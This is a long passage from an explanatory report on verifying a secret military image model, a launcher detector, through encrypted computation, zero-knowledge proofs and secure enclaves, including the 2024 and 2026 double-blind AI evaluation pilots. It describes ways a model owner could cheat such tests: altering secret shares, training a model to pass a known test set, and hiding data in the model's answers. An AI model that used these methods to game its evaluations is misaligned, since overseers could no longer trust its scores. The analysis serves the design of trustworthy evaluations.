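Rajore and colleagues tested the cryptographic option on two machines, each with an Nvidia H100 chip, joined by a fast network. The image classifier VGG16 took 0.33 seconds for each image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 600 times slower than without the cryptography but about 2,700 times faster than the X-ray trial three years earlier. Processing 10,000 images generated 3,167 gigabytes of network traffic, or about 0.3 gigabytes per image, compared with 60 in the trial. Some of the improvement over the trial comes from a different model and better hardware.

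Larger models take more time and data. Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needed 12 seconds and about 39 gigabytes of network traffic per test item. Sending that much data would take roughly 12 seconds on its own, so faster chips would hardly help. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in one track of a privacy competition. That system makes a prediction in under 10 milliseconds, and the network again accounts for most of the time. Its task is easier than the launcher test, though, because its weights are public.

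### Speeds in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in homomorphic encryption have long compared their systems by running ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 32 × 32 pixel photographs. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), classifying one encrypted image took 2,271 seconds in 2022 and 255 seconds in 2023. *Cerium* (2025) cut this to 0.46 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip and matched the accuracy of the unencrypted model, which takes 0.002 seconds. By November 2026, *DuetFHE* (2026) could process two images together in 0.65 seconds on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

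A state that cannot buy American chips, or doesn't trust them, can run the computation more slowly on Huawei's Ascend chips. *NPUFHE* (2026) runs the same network on them in 9.9 seconds, compared with 811 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A launcher would be hard to recognise in 32 × 32 pixels. For ordinary photographs, usually 224 × 224 pixels, some of the best results come from combining the two methods. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and secret sharing for the non-linear steps. It takes 2.9 seconds per image for an 18-layer network and 14.6 seconds for a 50-layer one. The 50-layer network's accuracy falls only from 76.1% to 75.9%. *SecONNds* (2025), another combined system, takes 2.8 seconds with a smaller network.

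Times for homomorphic encryption alone vary widely. *NeuJeans* (2023) reports 5.35 seconds for its fastest network, while *FEnc²* (2026) needs about four minutes per image for an 18-layer network on one workstation card.

All of these are classifiers, which identify what a picture shows. A military model would more likely be a detector, which also locates each object. Ebel and colleagues were the first to run a detector on large images under homomorphic encryption. Their model had 139 million parameters and took 17.5 hours to process one image of 448 × 448 pixels. Ling and colleagues later ran the smallest YOLOv5, with 1.9 million parameters, on an image of 512 × 512 pixels in about two and a half hours, but they left out the last stage of detection.

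Both teams used a single processor thread, so their times are a poor guide to what modern chips could do. For ResNet-20, one B200 chip in *Cerium* was about 1,350 times faster than the single thread in *Orion*. The same speedup would cut 17.5 hours to under a minute, but neither team has shown this for a detector. *SecureV2X*, which uses secret sharing on graphics chips, takes 1.7 seconds for the smallest YOLOv5 and 26 seconds for the largest.

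### The bill for 1,000 launcher images

The last column of the table shows each measured time multiplied by 1,000, which assumes that one pair of machines, or one processor thread, processes the images one at a time.

| Source | Method | Model | Image size in pixels | Time per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soin and colleagues | Multi-party computation | X-ray classifier | 320 × 320 | 15 minutes | 10 days |
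| Rajore and colleagues | Multi-party computation | VGG16 classifier | 224 × 224 | 0.33 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | Combined | 50-layer classifier | 224 × 224 | 14.6 seconds | 4 hours |
| *SecureV2X* | Multi-party computation | Smallest YOLOv5 detector | 288 × 288 | 1.7 seconds | 29 minutes |
| *SecureV2X* | Multi-party computation | Largest YOLOv5 detector | 288 × 288 | 26 seconds | 7 hours |
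| Ling and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Smallest YOLOv5 detector | 512 × 512 | 2.5 hours | 103 days |
| Ebel and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | YOLO-v1 detector | 448 × 448 | 17.5 hours | 2 years |

Satellite images are usually much larger than these. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a scene one kilometre across is about 3,300 pixels wide, and a detector would have to search it in 144 tiles of 288 × 288 pixels. For 1,000 such scenes, the largest YOLOv5 would need about 43 days and 150 terabytes of traffic, and the smallest about three days. The tiles can be processed separately, so twenty pairs of machines could cut the 43 days to just over two. That would be feasible for a government if the inspection were held once or twice a year.

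These figures apply only if both sides follow the protocol and do no more than try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Rival governments might cheat. Suppose the model finds 90 launchers and the parties hold that total as shares of 340 and 750, where only the last three digits of the sum count. A model owner who adds 15 to its own share turns the total into 105, and the model passes. Rajore and colleagues point out that some protocols do not rely on honest behaviour, but the most efficient ones do. The drug-prediction system does not protect against dishonest parties, a problem left to future work. EzPC and *OptiPrime* also require both sides to know the model's architecture, which an armed force might want to keep secret along with the weights.

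### Hiding the predictions and checking the inputs

In the X-ray trial, the hospital received the model's prediction for every scan. In the launcher test, that would give the state a list of the launchers the model had missed. The parties would therefore have to keep both the predictions and the labels in shares, compare them in that form, and reveal only whether the total reached 100. This would take little extra computation, but the detection systems described here don't do it. *SecureV2X*, for example, sends the detected boxes to the owner of the image. With homomorphic encryption, the state would hold the key and could misreport the result unless the inspectorate held part of the key.

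In the U.S. government's demonstration *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, two parties calculate how well a model performs for different groups of people without revealing anyone's record to each other. This method would help only with scoring, the last step of the launcher test, because someone would first have to run the secret model on the secret images.

Encryption also doesn't prevent anyone from using decoys or a weaker model in the calculation. Rajore and colleagues also suggest letting an auditor open a random sample of the committed images, which could expose some decoys. But they add that a dishonest owner could still show the auditor one set of data and use another in the test. To rule that out, the owner would need to prove, without opening the remaining images, that the calculation used the data it had committed to.

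## Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the score was calculated from the committed data without revealing any of that data. Whoever produces the proof must know all of its inputs, so the method suits an armed force that owns both the model and the test images. Suppose an air force holds the launcher model and the 1,000 images come from its own reconnaissance archive. It wants to convince the inspectorate that the model finds at least 100 of the 200 launchers, without revealing the weights or any images.

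If a rival state held the images, neither side could generate the proof alone. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an earlier system, pvCNN, that combines proofs with homomorphic encryption so that many outside testers can check one model.

### Committing to the weights and the images

The air force first publishes a commitment to the weights and another to the labelled images. A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, meaning nobody can swap the file later. Commitments are often made with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that give the same string.

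A plain hash does not hide a short secret. Each label in the launcher test is either 1 (launcher) or 0 (no launcher), so the inspectorate could hash both values and see which one matched. The air force therefore joins a long random number ρ to each item m and publishes the commitment C = H(ρ‖m), where H is the hash function. To open the commitment, it reveals ρ and m, and the inspectorate recomputes the hash and checks that it equals C.

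A *Merkle tree* combines the 1,000 separate commitments into one. The air force hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single string, the root, remains. Blank entries bring the total to 1,024, so this takes ten rounds. To open one image later, the air force reveals the image, its random number and the ten neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. The hashes total 320 bytes with the American standard SHA-256. The inspectorate uses this information to recompute the root and check that it matches the published one, without learning anything about the other 999 images.

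### Turning the model into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, so the air force rounds its weights and pixels to whole numbers. It then writes the model as an *arithmetic circuit*, a long list of additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the claim as C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x is the public input, w is the secret *witness* and y is the public result. In the launcher test, x contains only the two commitments, the threshold and the cap on false alarms. The witness contains the weights, images, labels, random numbers and every intermediate value in the calculation.

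Non-linear steps such as ReLU are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 3). The air force then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Most of the remaining work consists of very long sums. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual method for checking them, called *sumcheck*, which reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. Suppose the air force has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17:

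1. The air force arranges the numbers in two rows, (3, 5) and (2, 7), with totals of 8 and 9. It sends the straight line that equals 8 at position 0 and 9 at position 1, which is 8 + r. The inspectorate checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The inspectorate picks a random position, say r = 4, where the line gives 12. The air force extends each column to that position. The first column goes from 3 to 2, so it reaches −1, and the second goes from 5 to 7, so it reaches 13. The inspectorate checks that −1 + 13 = 12.
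3. The inspectorate picks a random position on the line from −1 to 13, say s = 3, which gives −1 + 14 × 3 = 41. The air force then proves that the committed numbers really do give 41 at this point. For this it needs a *polynomial commitment*, which its owner can open at any such point without revealing the rest.

To claim a total of 18, the air force would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the random position. The error would carry through to step 3, where the check against the commitment would reveal it. With a prime of about 256 bits, the chance of escaping detection is negligible.

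The messages in this small example would reveal the secret numbers. To hide them, *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) sends such messages as commitments and blends the real calculation with a random one. Most systems also replace the inspectorate's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, which makes the proof a single file that anyone can check. The Sandia reviewers of the warhead protocol thought treaty partners would want to convince outside countries, and those countries could check this file too.

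### Proving the score

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) sets out a circuit for a test score in which the weights are secret but the test data are public. For the launcher test, the images and labels have to move into the secret witness too. The circuit then has five parts:

1. It recomputes both commitments from the secret files and compares them with the published ones.
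2. It runs the model on each image i and sets pᵢ to 1 if the model reports a launcher and to 0 if it doesn't.
3. It checks that every label yᵢ is 0 or 1, using the equation yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) = 0, and that the labels add up to 200.
4. It adds up yᵢpᵢ to count the launchers found, and (1 − yᵢ)pᵢ to count the false alarms.
5. It checks that the model found at least 100 launchers and stayed within the cap on false alarms.

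The last part, proving that the model found at least 100 launchers, needs an extra step because numbers that wrap around have no natural order. The air force subtracts 100 from the number of launchers found and proves that the result fits into seven binary digits, which can express 0 to 127. If the model found 112 launchers, the result is 12, which fits. If it found 93, the result is −7, which wraps around to p − 7 and is far too large to fit. The inspectorate learns that the model passed, but not whether it found 100 launchers or 200.

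### The 2024 demonstration

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration that worked for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends in a single message. Earlier work covered particular types of model. For example, according to *VeriLoRA*, a system called zkDT proved a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 small photographs in 250 seconds, with a proof of 287 kilobytes.

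South and colleagues used ezkl, an open-source toolkit that converts a model in a standard file format into a circuit. The toolkit also produces a large proving key for the model owner and a small verification key for everyone else. The owner then generates one proof for each test item. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so a checker can see that the same model produced all the answers.

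The test data were public and included handwritten digits, photographs of faces and programming problems. For a small image classifier with 19,800 weights, each proof took 3.1 seconds to produce and was 15 kilobytes. For a face-generating network with about a million weights, a proof took 142 seconds and was 1.9 megabytes. The slowest was nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 weights, which needed 46 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word). Its proof was 0.7 megabytes, but its proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Checking a proof took at most three seconds.

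The simplest way to publish such a result is to bundle all the proofs, but the bundle contains the model's answer to every item. South and colleagues describe a further circuit that checks the individual proofs and reveals only the final score, which is what the air force would need. This requires more computation, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the score.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

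Proofs for language models have become much faster. Benno and colleagues proved a nanoGPT of the same size in 14 seconds on a laptop, about 200 times faster than in 2024. In their comparison, ezkl itself took 237 seconds. The fastest systems that Xia and colleagues list now take roughly a third of a second per token to prove GPT-2, which has about 500 times as many weights.

The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported proofs for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. That is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a newer chip and with a model more than twice the size. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, points out that Attestable had not named its proof system. A rival government would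 want to examine that system before relying on it.

Progress on images is harder to measure because all five systems for proving a model's answers in Xia and colleagues' comparison are for language models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) proved the answer of ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 25.6 million weights, on a 224 × 224 pixel image. This took 6,270 seconds (about 1.7 hours) on a 64-thread server, and the proof was 85 kilobytes. The paper also covered RetinaNet, a detector that takes 800 × 800 pixel images. Rounding the numbers left the paper's models about as accurate as usual.

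Proofs take far less time for smaller images. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports about 15 seconds per video frame for a small network that detects faked faces. noze cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues in which a single processor core took 2.2 seconds per 32 × 32 pixel image to produce a proof for VGG-16, a classifier with 15.2 million weights.

| Source | Model | Weights | Input | Time to write the proof |
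|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Small image classifier | 19,800 | One handwritten digit | 3.1 seconds |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes |
| Benno and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | One pass | 14 seconds |
| noze | VGG-16 | 15.2 million | 32 × 32 pixels | 2.2 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 224 × 224 pixels | 1 hour 45 minutes |
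| Xia and colleagues | zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| Xia and colleagues | Attestable | 31 billion | One token | 0.02 seconds |

At the ResNet-50 speed, one server would take 73 days to process 1,000 small launcher images, and 45 years to process 1,000 full satellite scenes, each one kilometre across and cut into 225 tiles. At the VGG-16 speed, if the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the same scenes would take a single core about 280 days, or 64 cores between four and five days. The time for a military detector could fall anywhere in this range. The encrypted methods of the previous section are still faster, but the most efficient ones assume that both sides follow the rules, while a proof protects the inspectorate even if the air force does not.

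Proofs still take a lot of computation, partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The air force also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory. In *zkComposer* (2026), a machine with 192 cores needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had produced in less than a tenth of a second. Larger models take longer to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that the large version of GPT-2 took five times as long as the small one. In a test on 1,000 images, the air force can save some work by committing to the weights once and reusing that commitment for every image.

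*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of four vendors offered zero-knowledge proofs, and judged that the proofs still needed research and development. Its main concern was the delay and cost for commercial services. Delay matters less in an inspection, because the air force can run the model on the day and deliver the proofs weeks later. Re-running a random sample of the work would cost less, but someone would have to see that sample.

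### Hiding the architecture

Many of these proofs keep the weights secret but reveal the model's *architecture*, meaning the type, number and size of its layers. This is because the inspectorate needs to know which circuit it is checking, and the circuit follows the model's structure. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show, for example, whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer. An enemy could use the architecture to build a similar model and practise fooling it.

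Newer systems have not settled whether a proof can hide a model's architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer and publishes a commitment at each boundary, so anyone can count the layers. Benno and colleagues write that proofs can potentially hide the architecture as well. Their own system checks each operation against a committed description of the model, which suggests a way to do this, but they present hidden architecture only as a possibility for the field.

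The air force could add dummy layers to hide the real number, as South and colleagues suggest, but this would make the proof larger. It could also use a well-known public architecture and keep only the weights secret. The size of the calculation would still reveal some information, although many systems round it up to the next power of two, which leaves only a rough estimate.

### What a valid proof leaves open

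A valid proof shows that the committed weights, images and labels give the stated score, but it doesn't show where the images and labels came from. The air force could run its model on 1,000 pictures of clouds, label as launchers whichever 200 the model flagged, and then commit to those images and labels. The model would score 100%, and the proof would still be valid. South and colleagues note that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". They suggest attaching separate proofs of facts about the data, linked to the same commitment. One of these could show that every image carries a satellite's digital signature, but not that the labels are right.

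Even genuine, well-labelled images do not help much if the air force trained its model to pass on them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dishonest model owner who knew the test data in advance. The owner built a training set so that a model honestly trained on it scored over 99% on the test but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. A proof that the training followed the rules would not have exposed this, because the owner had tampered only with the training data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't expose it either. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable.

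The proposed remedy is to make the owner commit to the model before seeing the test data, and to use fresh data each time. This is difficult when the same party owns both the model and the data. If the air force commits to the model first, it cannot train on the images, but it can still choose labels to match the model's answers. Committing to the images before the model exists prevents it from copying the model's answers as labels, but lets it train on the images. The inspectorate could reduce the problem by naming the places and dates for new photographs after the air force commits to the model, then inspecting a few of the photographs at random to check their labels.

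The proof also does not show that the air force uses the tested model in the field. A commercial customer can challenge a company to prove that a particular answer came from the weights with the published hash, but South and colleagues concede that even this shows only that the company has a model that could have given the answer. To make such a challenge, an inspectorate would need answers from a military model in use, which it would rarely have.

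The proofs also depend on an honest setup. Many proof systems, including ezkl, start from public parameters created using a secret random number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Usually, many parties each contribute part of the number and then delete their part, which is safe if at least one of them actually deletes it. If rival governments each contributed, each would need to trust only itself.

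### Committing early: records of nuclear warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) shows how a state could commit to secret military records as it creates them and open small parts later. The protocol would let the United States and Russia monitor each other's warheads, including the shorter-range ones that past treaties did not limit. A team that included Perry and Zhukov demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

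Each warhead has a "passport", a series of records with fields such as the time, location, status, operation and people responsible. Whenever a warhead is moved or repaired, its owner does the following:

1. It hides each field separately with its own random number and combines the fields in a Merkle tree.
2. It includes the root of the warhead's previous record as one of the fields, so that the records form a chain and any later change to an old one breaks the chain.
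3. It sends the other country the new root, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. These might say, for example, that a certain rail journey must take between 72 and 80 hours.

At agreed intervals, the other country picks some commitments and asks to see particular fields. Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service at the Pantex plant in Texas and then repairs it. Russia receives a commitment for each step but cannot read or link them. If Russia later asks for the location, operation and previous root in the second record, it learns that a repair took place at Pantex. It can also link the two records and work out from the rules that the first one described an inactive warhead at Pantex. Russia learns nothing about the warhead's parts or the people who handled it.

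Because neither country trusts the other's cryptographic standards, the protocol hashes everything twice, once with the American SHA-256 and once with the Russian GOST function. A cheater would have to break both to swap a record. Hashing twice slows the proofs, which each take about four minutes to prepare and 33 minutes to generate. Checking one takes less than 25 milliseconds. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, one common step would need about 200 times fewer equations than with SHA-256 alone. A launcher test would also have to choose between the national standards and a faster hash, since its circuit has to recompute the commitments to the images.

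The air force could commit to its image archive in the same way, with the picture, date, place and label as separate fields. Years later, the inspectorate could open the date and place of one record without seeing the picture, and compare them with a commercial satellite image from the same day. Committing early would stop the air force from deleting difficult images or changing labels after a disappointing result. If the inspectorate drew the test images at random from the whole archive, the air force could not pick easy ones.

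But commitments cannot guarantee that a record is true. The air force could enter a false label on the first day, leave an image out of the archive, or keep several archives and present the most favourable one. A rule that every image must join a single chain would prevent the last of these if the air force registered the chain at the start.

Perry and Zhukov rely on the national databases that both countries use to manage their warheads. They argue that a state has strong reasons to keep these accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and foreign intelligence might notice a discrepancy. Analysts depend on a working reconnaissance archive every day, which gives the air force some of the same incentive to keep it accurate. But the air force could falsify a set of images assembled only for an inspection without disrupting its own operations.

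## Secure enclaves: the pilots of 2024 and 2026, and attacks on the hardware

Encrypted computation and zero-knowledge proofs can make a model hundreds of times slower or more. A secure enclave usually slows it by only a few percent, because the chip calculates with unencrypted numbers and encrypts them only when it writes them to memory. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. Outside evaluators have used an enclave to test a secret commercial model on secret questions, though not on military images.

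### The chain of trust

A state that uploads its launcher images to someone else's computer needs to know that nobody can read them there and that the computer runs only the agreed program. Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* how a chip can provide evidence of both.

The manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory modules and read them should find only scrambled data.

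The chip also keeps a record of the software. A computer starts up in layers, from the chip's firmware through the operating system to the test program, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation report. If the model owner added one line to the test program to copy the images, the program's hash would change and the report would no longer match the expected hashes.

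A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Engineers deal with this through *reproducible builds*. They publish the source code and make sure it always compiles to the same runnable file, bit for bit. The state's engineers can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. They can also leave this to others, because a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

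Before uploading any images, the state would make four checks:

1. It sends the enclave a random number, which has to appear in the report. This rules out an old report from before someone changed the software.
2. It checks that the signature on the report leads back to a certificate from the chip's maker.
3. It compares every hash in the report with the values its engineers expect.
4. It takes from the report a public key that the enclave created at start-up, and uses it to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave.

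The model owner makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Intel and AMD keep the source code of their microcode and security firmware secret, so nobody outside the two companies can rebuild these lowest layers. A user can refuse any version older than one they choose. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so the operator of a machine cannot use it to single out a victim. Even so, an enclave reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. Trask and colleagues describe a system in which the chip maker and the computer's operator would have to work together to cheat the user.

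The software inside the enclave also has to be safe. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the report was sent and change the program. Engineers therefore disable remote logins, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict what the programs can send out. They also need a way to stop trusting software that turns out to be flawed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for running AI safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves. The hashes also serve this purpose there, since a verifier can stop accepting reports that contain the hash of a flawed version.

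### The 2024 pilot: GPT-2 and five rows of data

Enclaves protect a customer from the operator of a computer, but an AI test also has to protect two users of the same enclave from each other. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial of this two-way protection by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask and colleagues knew of no earlier practical test in which two organisations used the enclave in Nvidia's H100 chip.

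The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public question set called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's data. Each organisation put its file on its own server, with a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions. Both organisations then read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The real files travelled over an encrypted connection to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

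The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the model and return the result. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation.

The arrangement hid the weights and the questions but little else. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. The participants also relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the attestation, although another organisation could have done this. The files were public, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave, and the pilot tested the procedure more than the security.

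### The 2026 pilot: a secret model and unused prompts

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this kind of test mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training, and suggests that government bodies with sensitive tests could also use it.

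Two evaluators tested the model in separate runs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

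AVERI's test ran on a single machine in Google's cloud with one H100 chip. Its Intel processor used TDX, a technology that encrypts the memory of a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that may share a server with others. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the exchange in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers the test questions and the evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
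2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report on its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the questions. They can skip this step if they use standard formats.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, blacking out secret passages if necessary.
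6. Each party reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed.

The enclave runs nothing without approval from both sides, so neither could secretly repeat the test. But whoever hosted the enclave could switch it off if the test seemed to be going badly, and blame a fault.

Blacked-out code is risky because a party that cannot read it cannot tell whether it sends secrets out. The designers address this with an *allow-list*: a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only operations on an agreed list. This works because any AI model, even a secret one, consists of small, public, standard operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and most of these cannot send anything over a network. A model owner could then hide the order and size of its model's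 layers, while the state could be confident that the hidden code did only arithmetic. An evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way, using a list that also excludes operations that could reveal the weights.

The allow-list did not cover everything. Gemini uses Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering for a pilot, so some of the code ran without full inspection. The team told AVERI, which accepted this.

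Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and the build process has passed an external validation. AVERI could confirm that the enclave ran the version Google had published, but could not rebuild that version to check that it matched the source code.

Google owned the model, operated the computer, and ran the services that signed and verified the computer's attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves is that the operator and the chip maker have little reason to conspire against the user. But AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, so it still relied partly on Google's good faith. That may be reasonable for a safety benchmark, but a state could hardly rely on a rival's good faith to protect images of its nuclear launchers.

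*Double Blind Evals* shows that two willing organisations can agree on such a test and run it, but it gives no scores for the model. Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

### If the evaluator must not see the data

In the main run, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs, and had its own staff grade them. The evaluator therefore saw the test data. This works for an inspectorate that owns its images, but in the launcher example the images belong to a state that won't show them to anyone.

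The grading would then have to take place inside the enclave. This is easy for images of launchers, because the state has already labelled each one, so a short program can score the answers and release only a pass or fail. Written answers are harder to grade without people. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes an official test that uses a group of specially tuned AI models as graders. Such graders could run in the enclave too.

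The inspectorate would also need proof that the enclave had used the right files, because the attestation report covers the software but not necessarily the weights or the images. The test program could hash both and release the hashes with the result, in a message signed with the enclave's key. The inspectorate would compare them with the commitments that the model owner and the state had published earlier. This would link the score to the files as a zero-knowledge proof does, with almost no extra computation, but only if the enclave is secure.

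Evaluators who read a model's answers can also notice when a test has gone wrong. If a programming error fed every image to the model upside down, the model might find 40 launchers instead of 120, and the inspectorate would see only that the model had failed. The parties could catch many such errors by first testing the model in the same enclave on commercial satellite images that all of them may see, and checking that its score matches the one it gets outside the enclave.

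Hidden code is another reason to release as little as possible. The allow-list stops that code from sending data over a network, but not from hiding data in the model's answers. If the model owner received all 1,000 answers, one yes or no per image, the code could use them to encode a 1,000-bit message. If the image files contained coordinates, that message could give the positions of more than 20 launchers to within about ten metres. Releasing only a pass or fail would limit the leak to one bit. The state should also remove the coordinates before the test.

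Three parties instead of two would have to approve the code, and the inspectorate would have to read the scoring program especially carefully because it could not check the result by hand. The inspectorate would still have to trust the state's labels, as it would with cryptographic methods.

Medical researchers have already evaluated encrypted imaging models in an enclave. They used MedPerf, the MLCommons platform for testing models on hospital data, with Google's Confidential Space, the service that also hosted the 2026 pilot.

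### What the protection costs in speed

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure in the pilot. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that performance is 98% of normal. At a 5% slowdown, the VGG16 image classifier that Rajore and colleagues tested would process 1,000 small images in about 0.6 seconds, compared with five and a half minutes under multi-party computation.

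The overhead is higher when an inspector wants to look inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, using enclaves from the company Tinfoil. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute, to copy the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers study these for evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

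The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. Most of the difference comes from traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. The AI chips calculate at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but everything that passes between them and the main processor must be encrypted. A language model takes hundreds of instructions to produce each token, so the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The tool cannot copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction separately, which increases the traffic and the time spent on encryption.

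Another set of runs separated the two effects:

| How the model ran | Time without enclave protection | Time with it | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded instructions | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| Sending instructions one by one | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| One by one, copying activations | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

Sending instructions one by one causes nearly all the extra overhead, and it makes the model more than three times slower even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could keep the recording for most layers and drop it only for the layers being studied. A slowdown of this size would hardly matter in an inspection anyway.

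Size is not much of an obstacle for image models either. The 2026 pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a detector with 139 million weights, like the one Ebel and colleagues ran under homomorphic encryption, takes up about half a gigabyte. The pilot's designers say that the largest language models will need clusters of protected chips.

### Attacks with a small circuit board

All these guarantees depend on the chip keeping its keys secret and its memory protected. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

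Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed an attack called WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed another called Battering RAM. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers used in the attacks at between $50 and $1,000, and KU Leuven says its interposer cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Intel, both can expose what its SGX enclaves protect, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

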